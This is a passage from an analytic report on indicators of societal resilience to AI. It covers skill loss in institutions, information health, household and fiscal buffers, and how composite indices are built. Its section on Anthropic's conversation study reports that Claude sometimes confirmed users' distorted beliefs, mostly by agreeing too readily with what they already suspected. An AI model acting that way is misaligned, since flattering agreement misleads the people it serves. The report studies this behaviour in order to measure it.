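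C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − αU)

D is the share of decisions that the institution delegates to AI, and U is 1 if human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 8%, and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. The loss from full delegation alone would halve capacity in about eight years, and both losses together would halve it in less than four.

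The sources for the 8% include, as Sahoo reports them, losses of 8% a year when the UK privatised prisons, 5–15% per task cycle when manufacturers outsourced work, and 10–15% a month when people in an experiment relied on AI. These are losses of different things over different periods. A loss of 10% a month compounds to 72% a year, but Sahoo compares the monthly figures directly with yearly ones and concludes that 8% is conservative. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one source for the loss from disuse, is a questionable basis for estimating how fast professionals lose their skills.

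When Sahoo varies the rates, the point of no return arrives between 8 and 50 years from the start, and Sahoo treats the fact that it always arrives as support for the model. But the equation has no term for training or hiring, so capacity must fall at any positive rates. Sahoo also checks the model against American federal spending on prevention, which by the paper's figures fell by 39% between 2007 and 2024. That is about 2.8% a year, roughly a third of the assumed rate, and most of the period came before generative AI.

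A hospital that drilled its staff every month would do better in a test of unaided work than one that never did, but a rate of skill loss borrowed from elsewhere would be 8% a year for both. Such a rate can still help in deciding how often to test. If skills fade by 8% a year, an annual test is probably frequent enough, but if they fade by 10% a month, most of the skill would be gone before the next test.

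### Choosing among the indicators

For most institutions, the best starting point is to measure output and regularly test how well people work without AI, using the same tasks each time and starting before AI is adopted. The other indicators help explain a change or decide where to test next.

| Indicator | What it stands for | Data source | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases cleared, waiting times | Output on ordinary days | Court, hospital and agency statistics | Improves while reserves shrink |
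| Staff who did the task unaided in the past year | Ability to work without AI | Training and recertification records | Counts practice on easy cases; misses retired staff |
| New trainees | Future supply of skilled staff | Colleges and professional registers | Falls for other reasons, such as low pay |
| Unaided performance before and after adoption | Skill lost or gained through using AI | Clinical registries, repeated tests | Changes in patients or workload look like lost skill; ordinary learning hides a loss |
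| Share of normal work done in the last fallback test | Working manual procedure | Operators' drill records | Staff rehearse, or managers choose a quiet day |
| Effective number of suppliers | Protection against a single failure | Purchasing records, traced to the underlying model and data centre | Separate products share a hidden dependency |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers find | Capacity to review AI output | Internal audits | Planted errors are easier to spot than real ones |
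| AI risk in annual reports | Attention from company boards | Company filings, as in Jaworski and Sutton | Follows fashion and legal advice; omits public bodies |

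## Indicators of damage to information systems

A society's information system consists of the newsrooms, laboratories, courts, reference works and online platforms through which people find things out. In a shock, it has to establish what happened quickly and in a form that people who disagree will accept. For example, after a flood, a rumour might spread that the tap water is poisoned, along with a convincing photograph of dead fish. The city has to find out whether this is true before people drink contaminated water or stop using safe water, and even residents who dislike the mayor have to believe the answer.

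A society's ability to recognize a problem, such as unsafe drinking water, depends on several things that researchers could measure beforehand. It needs a steady supply of new knowledge from people who investigate firsthand, such as those who test the water. It also needs several independent sources, because if everyone relied on one source, its mistakes would reach everybody. How quickly people can establish whether a claim is true depends on how much time and money it takes to check, and whether they accept the result depends on whether they trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. The accuracy of public beliefs shows how well these parts have worked together.

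### What people believe and what checking costs

Accuracy is easiest to measure on a question with a known answer. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026), a paper on the health of science, reports that about 48% of Americans attribute global warming mostly to human activity, although climate scientists almost unanimously do. The figure has barely moved since 2016, which is weak evidence that chatbots have not damaged this belief. But many people answer such questions according to their politics, and an old controversy is a poor guide to how fast they would learn something new and urgent, such as whether their water is safe. A better test would survey a sample of people about a major event one day after it happened and again a week later, then score their answers once investigators had established the facts.

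Science has some of the best records of how much work checking takes, because journals ask other scientists to review papers before publication. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson et al., 2024) found that the yearly number of indexed articles grew by about 47% between 2016 and 2022. That was before ChatGPT, so the load was already rising without it. Submissions to the AI conference NeurIPS rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, though much of that increase reflects the popularity of the field.

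Submission counts can also miss a rise in the work of checking. Suppose a journal gets 1,000 papers a year, rejects 400 for obvious sloppiness and sends 600 to reviewers. If AI makes the 400 bad papers fluent but no better, the journal may have to send out all 1,000, and reviewers' work rises by two thirds while submissions stay the same. *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) found signs of this. Scientists who took up AI writing tools produced between 24% and 89% more papers, depending on their field and background, and sophisticated prose stopped being a sign of a good paper. Officials who receive masses of AI-written letters have a similar problem. Journals should therefore publish how many reviews they need per accepted paper and how long each review takes. These figures would also capture any time AI saves reviewers.

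### The supply of human-made knowledge

The best-known series here is Wikimedia's count of human page views on Wikipedia. Pew Research Center reports that in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation said these were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the foundation worries that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers to write articles and fewer donors to fund them.

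The size of the reported fall in Wikipedia's human traffic is uncertain because it depends on telling people from bots. In May 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation noticed a surge of apparently human traffic, mostly from Brazil, and revised its bot detection. Until then, human visits had seemed to be holding up, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The published chart has revised figures only from April 2025, so the comparison may be between a stricter count for 2025 and a looser one for 2024. Bots account for about 35% of page views, according to the foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*. If their share was the same in 2024 and one in seven of their views was counted as human, that year's human count would have been nearly 8% too high, about as much as the whole reported fall.

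The cause of the decline is also uncertain. The foundation's Marshall Miller attributes it to social media as well as generative AI, in remarks that FlowingData reproduces. Page views also measure reading, whereas the concern is about writing. Someone who gets a correct answer from an AI summary of Wikipedia loses nothing immediately, but there would be a loss if articles stopped being updated. Better indicators would therefore be the number of active editors and how soon they correct planted or accidental errors. Contributions are also the relevant measure for Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions and where activity has fallen.

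Another approach is to estimate how much new text AI writes. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) projected word frequencies for 2024 from earlier years, then looked for words, such as "delves", that appeared much more often than projected. It concluded that authors had used AI on at least 13.5% of that year's biomedical abstracts. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell et al., 2025) ran a detector on 186,000 newspaper articles and classed about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated.

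Both estimates are already dated because AI use is changing so quickly, and both methods become less reliable as writers learn to avoid telltale words. A more basic flaw is that they measure who wrote the text rather than who found the facts. A chemist may use AI to polish her English when reporting an experiment she ran, and a reporter may rewrite a press release by hand without adding any information. Counting the council meetings that reporters attend would measure the supply of local knowledge better than any AI-text detector.

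The closest regular measure of source diversity is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, an annual survey across dozens of countries. Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% of people in 2025 to 10% in 2026, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*, though it stayed at 4% in the UK and 6% in the US. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of active users regularly click through to the original sources. People who use one chatbot could still be getting news from the same five newsrooms as people who use five news sites, but the survey does not measure this. To find out, researchers would have to ask each chatbot the same questions every month and count the outlets behind its answers. AI may not always narrow the range of sources, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that scientists who used AI cited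 a wider range of earlier work.

### What a fall in trust can mean

The Reuters Institute survey also found that 37% of people trusted the news in 2026, down from 40% a year earlier. People are right to trust the news less if it has become less reliable, so the fall is not necessarily damage.

Suppose a town has two newspapers, the Courier and the Echo, and 70% of residents trust each. The Echo then starts publishing AI text that nobody has checked.

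| | Trust the Courier | Trust the Echo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Residents notice the difference | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Residents give up on both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A survey that asks about "the news" would find the same 20-point fall in both cases. But in the flood, the residents who noticed the difference would be better off, because 70% of them would believe the Courier's report on the water and most would ignore the Echo's. The useful indicator is the gap between trust in reliable and unreliable sources, which widens from 0 to 40 points when residents notice the difference and stays at 0 when they don't. To calculate it, someone has to rate how reliable each outlet is, and people who reject the rater as partisan will reject the indicator as well.

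Trust in AI should also be judged against the quality of its answers. Press Gazette reports that about a fifth of people trust answers from chatbots, and such low trust may be justified. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Those assistants are now out of date, so more trust may be justified today. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news. They may have learned from experience that it is good, or they may use it because they already trusted it.

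### When politicians call a true story fake

People can also become too sceptical of things that are true. If anything could be fabricated, a politician caught in a real scandal can claim that the evidence is fake. Researchers call the benefit of such false claims the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between 2020 and 2022.

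Participants saw a text or video report of a real politician's scandal, followed by either no response or one that the researchers had written for the politician. The written response was an apology or a false claim. Some false claims stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, while others accused opponents of spreading lies, to rally the politician's own side. Both kinds raised support for the politician across party lines, more than silence or an apology did. They were effective against text reports but largely ineffective against video, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

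That last result is a problem for trust surveys, because a true report can lose much of its effect without changing how people answer "do you trust the news?". The difference between text and video matters more for attributing a loss to AI. Politicians were calling written stories fake long before generative AI, so the dividend on text cannot simply be attributed to AI. Video was still hard to fake well when these experiments ran. Repeating them every year with the same scripts could show whether the dividend on video had begun to rise, which would be much better evidence of a loss due to AI. Even then, the experiments would not show how people behave after weeks of argument and counter-evidence, because participants read a single denial once.

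### Conversations that only the developer can see

Surveys reach people after they have formed a belief, while AI developers hold records of conversations in which some beliefs form. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

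The researchers looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person comes to hold false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Someone's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each. A small AI model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, the larger model also checked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message the AI had written.

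Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, and signs of actions the user's own values would not support appeared in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues regard the last two figures as probable lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may not return to say so. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in conversations about software (under 1%), though software made up some 40% of use. The AI seldom invented the falsehood and more often agreed too readily with what the user already suspected.

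The exact rates deserve some caution. The model's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate case rated as severe as agreement. The study's breakdown of distorted beliefs covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. At the published rate, roughly 1,140 of these would be rated severe. If the model had wrongly rated just 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, those errors would make up about a quarter of the severe total.

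Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend in a different dataset of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of two new Claude models, but the rise was too gradual for the release alone to explain it.

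A change in who leaves ratings might explain part of the increase. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying, and 400 of the others are complaints about basic errors. If a better model eliminates those errors and the complaints about them, 30 of the remaining 600 conversations are worrying. The rate has risen from 3% to 5%, although no more users are at risk. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility and do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

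Another limitation of the study as an indicator for a whole society is that the most common subject of distorted belief was what someone else was thinking or feeling. If a chatbot wrongly convinces a man that his sister despises him, he has been harmed, but his town can still find out whether its water is safe. The study also has no comparison with what users would have believed without Claude, and some might have found the same encouragement on an internet forum.

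Developers' data could still be very useful in a crisis. Within days of a disaster, long before a survey could, a company could measure how often its assistant had confirmed a false account of it. Ordinary satisfaction figures could not replace this measurement, because users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential more approval than average. But outsiders cannot rerun the analysis, the company decides what to count, and in this case one Claude model graded conversations held mostly with other Claude models. Sharma and colleagues have published their prompts, so other developers could apply the same scale. An outside auditor with access to a fixed set of old transcripts could also check whether a change in the figures came only from a change in the grader.

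### Science as a worked case

Science has unusually good records and an unusually clear purpose, so it is a fair test of whether anyone can measure slow damage to an information system. Sobkowicz argues that science could be weakening beneath healthy figures for papers and researchers, much as a bridge corrodes while traffic flows over it. He borrows his equations from the engineering of such failures. Damage, ω, runs from 0 for a sound structure to 1 for a broken one, and the remaining material has to carry the whole load, so

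effective load = load / (1 − ω)

Damage then grows faster as the effective load rises:

rate of damage = C × (effective load)^ν

C and ν are constants that depend on the material. Under a constant load, this equation implies that a structure with damage ω has used up 1 − (1 − ω)^(ν+1) of its life. If ν = 3, a value chosen here for illustration, a bridge has only 16% damage halfway through its life and 44% when a tenth of its life is left. An inspector who assumed that damage grew steadily would greatly overestimate the time left.

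Nobody knows whether science follows such a law, or what C and ν would be if it did. Sobkowicz fits no data and treats the analogy as a source of hypotheses. He proposes starting with four measures of health and tracking whether they rise or fall, since nobody knows what level is healthy.

| Measure | How to observe it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs per researcher | Index of how far papers redirect their field | Researchers dispute the index; mature fields may score lower |
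| Share of output that repeats or corrects earlier work | Replications, corrections, retractions | More retractions may mean more errors or better policing |
| Public trust and legitimacy | Surveys, academic freedom, stable funding | Averages hide pockets of distrust |
| Appeal and availability of research careers | Moves from PhD to permanent post, insecure jobs | No agreed way to combine the figures |

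By the first measure, the average paper became about 90% less disruptive between 1945 and 2010, though critics attribute this to the way the index works. The measured decline predates generative AI, so generative AI did not cause it. A survey of almost 72,000 people in 68 countries found moderately high trust in scientists. But an earlier survey found that a third of people in France disagreed that vaccines were safe, compared with 7% worldwide, and in an epidemic such local distrust would matter more than the global average.

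AI is a small part of the paper. Sobkowicz lists machine-written text and fake references among the possible signs of damage, and suggests that people may stop consulting experts if a chatbot always has an answer. He adds that it is disputed whether AI raises or lowers trust overall. He does not claim to know whether science is nearing collapse or only under strain.

He also concedes that two kinds of failure are "very difficult to measure": harm to society from research, and loss of integrity in the body of knowledge as false findings accumulate faster than anyone corrects them. He does not rank the kinds of failure by importance, but loss of integrity bears most directly on establishing what happened.

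The most direct way to measure the reliability of published research is to repeat a sample of studies and see how many hold up. A well-known project in psychology reproduced 36 of 97 results, or 37%. With samples of that size, chance alone could move the figure by about 14 percentage points from one round to the next. A fall from 37% to 30% would be serious, but researchers would have to repeat several hundred studies in each round to detect it reliably.

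## Indicators of thinner economic buffers

Someone who loses a job lives first on savings and unemployment benefit. If many people lose their jobs at once, the government has to spend more while it collects less tax, so it must be able to borrow. AI could shrink or enlarge each of these buffers.

### Household savings

The savings that matter most in a shock are liquid, which means a household can spend them within days without borrowing or selling its home. Researchers can divide these savings by the household's essential monthly spending to find how many months they would last.

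The United States has a good annual survey of household financial buffers. According to the Federal Reserve's *Savings and Investments*, 55% of adults in 2025 had set aside enough to cover three months of expenses, down from 59% in 2021. Another 15% could have covered those expenses by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30% could not have covered them by any of these means.

These answers are only rough. In the same survey, just 50% said they could pay a $2,000 bill from savings "right now", although three months of expenses would usually come to more than that. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people count retirement funds they would touch only after losing a job. Bank records would give firmer figures if researchers could combine each household's accounts.

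The share of adults who would cover a $400 emergency with cash or its equivalent fell from 68% in 2021 to 63% in 2022 and has stayed there since, according to American Banker's *Fed survey*. The decline came too early to attribute to generative AI. The stable share since 2022 doesn't show that AI has had no effect, because other changes could have offset its effect.

An invented example shows why savings matter as much as income. Two households each take home $4,000 a month and need $3,000 for essentials. One has $10,000 in savings and the other has $1,000. Both lose three months' pay, and each needs $9,000 for essentials over that time. The table shows how much money each household has left or is short, with and without a benefit that replaces half their pay.

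| | Started with $10,000 | Started with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | $1,000 left | $8,000 short |
| Benefit of half their pay | $7,000 left | $2,000 short |

Without the benefit, the second household runs out of money after ten days. If it can borrow the $8,000 at 2% a month, repaying it at $1,000 a month will take about nine months once it has work again. If nobody will lend to it, it may lose its home. The first household avoids this but is left with $1,000, the amount the second started with. Another layoff that year could do it the same damage, so researchers should also record how long households take to rebuild their savings.

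AI could reduce household savings by putting people out of work or holding down their pay. It could also increase savings by raising pay, or by making services such as legal advice cheaper so that households can save more. Cheaper services would help less with making existing savings last, because a household without pay mostly needs money for rent and food.

To tell these effects apart, researchers could compare occupations. If AI is thinning the buffer, savings should fall more among translators, say, than among plumbers with similar incomes, even as output per translator rises. If savings fall equally in both groups, the cause is more likely something that affects everyone, such as interest rates. In Britain, 6.5 million households will probably face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, with a median increase of £100 a month, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England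 sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

Even this comparison could miss part of AI's effect. The Bank of England's November 2026 *Financial Stability Report* suggests that AI investment may be helping to push up real interest rates worldwide by increasing the demand for capital. If so, AI would also be costing the plumbers money.

### Unemployment insurance

Two figures describe how much protection unemployment insurance gives. Coverage is the share of unemployed people who receive a benefit, and the replacement rate is the benefit as a percentage of their former pay. If 40% of people who lose similarly paid jobs receive half their former pay, insurance replaces 20% of the group's lost income. If the replacement rate rises to 60% but coverage falls to 30%, insurance replaces only 18%, even though each recipient gets more.

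Neither figure accounts for delays in payment. If the first payment takes six weeks, the household with $1,000 needs about $4,500 to cover its expenses until then. Delay was a danger in 2020, when American states needed retired programmers to keep their benefit systems running.

AI could reduce coverage if employers replace staff with software and a few freelancers, since many schemes exclude the self-employed. Graduates who never find a first job may lack the work record needed to qualify, and people whose occupation is disappearing may still be looking for work when their benefits end. On the other hand, AI could speed up claims, and higher output could pay for better benefits.

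Buffers would appear to be thinning if unemployment benefits replaced a smaller share of lost pay and more people exhausted their benefits, especially in occupations where AI does much of the work. Shorter waits for benefits and a rising share of pay replaced would suggest the opposite. A new law can suddenly produce either pattern, so researchers should apply one fixed set of benefit rules to the people who lose their jobs each year. Any change that remains comes from the kinds of work people had and how long they are unemployed.

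### The government's room to borrow

Fiscal room is how much more a government could borrow in an emergency before lenders demanded much higher interest. Nobody can observe this limit directly, so analysts look at public debt as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. The ratio changes each year by roughly

(r − g) × debt ratio + primary deficit

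where r is the average interest rate on the debt, g is the growth rate of GDP in cash terms, and the primary deficit is the gap between spending and revenue before interest, as a share of GDP. Suppose a country has debt equal to 100% of GDP and no primary deficit.

| | r | g | Yearly change in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 4% | 4% | None |
| AI raises growth | 4% | 5% | Falls by about 1 point |
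| AI raises growth and interest rates | 5% | 5% | None |
| AI raises interest rates only | 5% | 4% | Rises by about 1 point |

According to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), financial markets expected AI-driven growth to help governments carry their debts. The Bank warned that a change in this expectation could have wider consequences for government bond markets. By November, government bond yields had reached near two-decade highs in several advanced economies, and debt ratios were still rising worldwide. AI was at most part of the reason. The Bank attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, driven by energy prices and resilient growth.

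A government can therefore pay more to borrow years before any extra growth arrives. The debt ratio alone would be slow to show this, because existing bonds keep their interest rates until they mature. Researchers should also track interest payments as a share of revenue, and compare the yield on new bonds with growth forecasts. If AI is adding fiscal room, growth should rise by more than borrowing costs.

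### Taxes that depend on wages

Most governments tax wages and profits differently, so the same national income can yield different amounts of revenue depending on how it is split between them. Suppose a country's income is 1,000, of which 600 is wages taxed at 30% and 400 is profits taxed at 15%. It collects 180 + 60 = 240, three quarters of it from wages. If AI moves 100 from wages to profits, revenue falls to 150 + 75 = 225, even though national income is unchanged.

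The country would need about 6.7% more output, divided in the new way, to bring revenue back to 240. If AI raised output by 10%, revenue would reach 247.5, which is more than before. If companies reported some of the new profits abroad, output would have to grow by more than 6.7% to restore revenue.

The share of revenue that comes from wages measures exposure, but cannot show by itself whether a loss has begun. A fall in that share from 75% to 67%, for example, is harmless if total revenue keeps up with the need for spending. The warning sign is revenue falling as a percentage of GDP while profits rise and tax rates stay the same. Economists still dispute whether AI is causing the labour share to fall, but a finance ministry can calculate its exposure before that is settled.

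### Entry-level jobs

Junior staff often do the routine work that AI handles best, and they learn harder work while doing it. An employer that stops hiring them saves money immediately but creates a shortage of experienced people later.

Suppose a country has 1,000 senior structural engineers. Each year 50 retire, and 50 juniors who started five years earlier replace them. Employers then halve their junior hiring. The number of seniors stays at 1,000 for five years, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming seniors. It then falls by 25 a year, reaching 750 15 years after the cut. If employers reversed the cut at that point, the decline would continue for another five years.

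A single employer has little reason to prevent this, since it can hope to hire engineers its competitors trained. The country may also need fewer senior engineers. If AI lets each one do a third more work, 750 can do what 1,000 did before. That would be enough on ordinary days, but after an earthquake that also cut off the AI, the country would be 250 engineers short.

Researchers can track the share of new hires in an occupation who have no experience. A recession can also lower that share, so they should compare occupations that use AI heavily with others that are equally sensitive to recessions. They should also follow recruits for several years, because if juniors learn faster with AI, a smaller intake may still produce as many senior workers, and the buffer would be intact.

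Young people also have the least savings to live on if they can't find a first job. The Federal Reserve found that only 37% of Americans aged 18 to 29 have three months of expenses saved, compared with 71% of those aged 60 and over.

### Wealth tied to a few AI companies

According to the Bank of England, AI companies grew from about a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in 2022 to about half in June 2026. The index represents about half the value of the world's listed shares. Someone whose pension is in a fund that tracks global stock markets therefore has roughly a quarter of it in American AI companies, probably without having chosen to.

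Bonds offer less diversification away from AI than they used to. The largest data-centre operators now account for 10% of new investment-grade bonds worldwide, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. AI companies also finance one another. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 such deals since 2023, in which about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt went to companies that promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue in return. Because of these ties, a fund that holds ten of these companies may be much less diversified than it looks.

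The Bank of England modelled a collapse in which American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and borrowing becomes much more expensive for companies. British GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points, with about 36% of the fall due to lower share prices and about 50% due to higher corporate borrowing costs. The shock is within the range that British banks have survived in earlier tests. The analysis leaves AI's effects on the labour market to later work, so it gives little indication of how families would fare if they lost pay and savings together.

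Shares and mutual funds make up an estimated 31% of American households' net worth, up from 26% in 2000, at the height of the dotcom boom, according to Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026). This leaves households more exposed to a fall in share prices. A 45% fall in these holdings would cut their net worth by about 14%. The direct effect on spending could still be small. Using an estimate that people spend 2.6 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose, the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that a $3 trillion loss would cut consumption by about $80 billion, or 0.4%. He adds that the damage would be much more noticeable if the fall also changed the trend.

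Owning AI shares can strengthen or weaken a household's economic buffer, depending on the shock. If AI succeeds and replaces many workers, AI shares will probably rise, giving workers who own them some insurance against losing their jobs. If the boom collapses, people could lose their jobs and much of their savings at once. Americans who had been laid off were about twice as likely as others to have cashed out retirement money in the past year (9% against 4%), and in a collapse they would have to sell at low prices. The insurance also goes mainly to people with higher incomes, who need it least. Among people who have not retired, 89% of those with family incomes of $100,000 or more have a retirement account, compared with 15% of those below $25,000.

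A collapse in AI shares is a shock from AI, so a society's ability to withstand one is part of its resilience to AI. Holding AI shares can also reduce a society's general resilience. For example, a war could raise energy prices and bond yields, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that such increases could depress the value of AI assets. Savers would then have less to live on during a crisis unrelated to AI. To measure this exposure, researchers could identify the companies each fund invests in, reduce the value of its AI shares by 45%, and count the households that would still have three months of expenses saved.

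### Why averages mislead

Most wealth belongs to a minority of households, so national averages mainly reflect that minority. Suppose that three of ten households have $1,000 in savings, four have $10,000 and three have $30,000. Each household needs $9,000 to get through three months. An AI boom then raises the savings of the richest three to $40,000 each, while one of the middle four loses work and its savings fall to $4,000.

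| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean savings | $13,300 | $15,700 |
| Median savings | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Households with less than $9,000 | 30% | 40% |
| Total they lack | $24,000 | $29,000 |

The mean rises by 18% and the median stays the same, although another household can no longer get through three months without pay. The last row adds how far households fall below the line, which the percentage does not measure. If the household with $4,000 lost it all, the percentage would stay at 40%, but the total shortfall would grow to $33,000.

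In the American survey for 2025, the main savings figures did not change from the year before, but the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* reports that financial well-being declined among young adults, low-income families and Black adults. Rising prices or a weak job market could also have hurt these groups, so the declines alone are not evidence of an AI effect. To look for one, researchers would need the same savings figures by occupation, but the published tables divide people by income, age, race, disability and sex.

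## Combining indicators into an index

A composite index turns separate indicators, such as figures on hospitals, news and savings, into one score that a government can use to judge whether the country as a whole is becoming more resilient. Its builders rescale, weight and combine the indicators, and their choices at each step can determine which of two countries looks more resilient. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

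### From a definition to a score

The builder of an index first defines what it should measure, including the type of shock. Spare pumps, for example, belong in an index of resilience to floods but not in one of resilience to bank runs. Builders who skip this step tend to use whatever data governments already publish.

The next step is to select the indicators. Suppose an index gives equal weight to four, and three of them are waiting times in hospitals, courts and benefits offices. If AI improves each of those by 10 points while the fourth, the ability to work by hand, falls by 25, the index rises. For this reason, the Joint Research Centre (2005) stressed in an earlier guide that builders should check how indicators move together before combining them. The builder also has to decide how to handle gaps in the data. Few institutions publish tests of unaided work, and if the builder fills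 each gap with the average of the countries with data, a country that never tests gets an average score on that indicator.

Months of savings and percentages of work done can't be averaged until they are on one scale. A common method puts the worst country at 0 and the best at 100:

score = 100 × (value − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

This makes each country's score depend on the others. In the invented example below, the index is the plain average of a rescaled savings figure and the percentage of normal work that staff completed in the last fallback test.

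| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Months of expenses saved | 5 | 3 |
| Normal work done in last fallback test | 50% | 80% |
| Index when savings range from 1 to 5 months | 75 | 65 |
| Index after a country with 9 months of savings joins | 50 | 52.5 |

Country A falls behind Country B although nothing has changed in either. An index meant to track change over time should therefore keep the ends of its scale fixed from the start.

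Weighting and aggregation can also reverse a ranking. Two more invented countries have scores for their institutions, information systems and economic buffers. The arithmetic mean adds the three scores and divides by three, and the geometric mean multiplies them and takes the cube root.

| | Institutions | Information | Buffers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven country | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 |
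| Even country | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The uneven country scores higher than the other country on the arithmetic mean but much lower on the geometric mean. It would also score lower on the arithmetic mean if the weight on economic buffers were raised from a third to more than 37.5%. Few people could explain why the weight should be 33% rather than 40%.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean implies an assumption about how shocks affect a society. With an arithmetic mean, 10 extra points for the courts make up for 10 points lost from household savings, whatever the two scores are. That might be roughly true of a mild recession, in which a well-run state can get benefits to people quickly. The geometric mean better fits Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which weaknesses reinforce one another, because a very low score reduces it more than it would an arithmetic mean.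 But nobody has shown that the geometric mean describes how real societies respond to shocks.

The last step is sensitivity analysis. The builder reruns the index with every defensible choice and reports how much the rankings change. A country with uneven scores across indicators may rank above another in some runs and below it in others, in which case the index cannot rank the two.

### Adding and multiplying in two real indices

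The Fragile States Index, known until 2014 as the Failed States Index, adds up a country's scores on its indicators. In *The Failed States Index 2011* (2011), the Fund for Peace, an American non-profit, scored 177 countries from 0 to 10 on each of twelve indicators, such as group grievances and public services. Finland's total was 19.7 out of 120 and Somalia's was 113.4, where a higher total is worse. A sum ranks countries exactly as an arithmetic mean does, so moderate scores on other indicators can mask a few terrible ones.

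UN agencies, donors and the Joint Research Centre developed the INFORM Risk Index to show where humanitarian crises are likely. The index is the geometric mean of three dimensions: hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity. Multiplying the dimensions is sound because, in the words of the Joint Research Centre, "There is no risk if there is no physical exposure", however poor a country's hospitals.

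Borrowing this formula to penalise weak points would be a mistake, because INFORM measures risk. Subtracting each score from 100 to turn it into a risk gives the uneven country 10, 10 and 90, and the even country 40, 40 and 40. The geometric means are then 20.8 and 40, so the uneven country now looks much safer. The geometric mean therefore ranks the two countries in opposite orders depending on whether the builder scores strength or weakness. Another drawback of using INFORM to measure resilience is that a country's score improves if its hazards recede, even if its people would cope no better with the next one.

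An index can be well built and still measure the wrong thing. The *JRC statistical audit of the INFORM Risk index* (2024) examined the correlations among the index's 74 indicators across 191 countries and judged the index an adequate representation of most of the underlying data. This result supports how the indicators were combined, but it does not show whether high-scoring countries go on to have more crises.

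### What the scores showed before the Arab uprisings

Researchers use three tests of whether an index measures what it should. Content validity means that the indicators cover the concept and nothing else. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) described complaints that the Failed States Index penalises countries for being poor, and noted that 20 of the 25 worst performers were in Africa or the Middle East. Construct validity means that the index relates to other measures as theory predicts, for instance by agreeing with rival indices of the same concept. For resilience, the most important test and the hardest to pass is predictive validity, which means that scores from before a shock match what happens during it.

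The uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010 are one such test. Each edition of the index covers the previous calendar year, so the 2011 edition shows these countries just before the upheaval or, for Tunisia, as it started. The last column comes from the Fund for Peace's *The Failed States Index Rankings 2013* (2013).

| | 2010 edition | 2011 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria | 87.9 | 85.9 | 97.4 |
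| Libya | 69.1 | 68.7 | 84.5 |
| Tunisia | 67.5 | 70.1 | 76.5 |

Syria, Libya and Egypt were all improving on this measure. al-bab's *Failed States Index* (2010), a blog post about the Arab rankings, recorded Syria's move from "in danger" to the milder "borderline" category less than a year before its uprising. A sum can also hide a problem, as it did for Libya. Libya scored poorly on human rights (8.3), the legitimacy of the state (7.3) and divisions in its elite (about 7), but its other nine indicators averaged about 5, and its total ranked it 111th.

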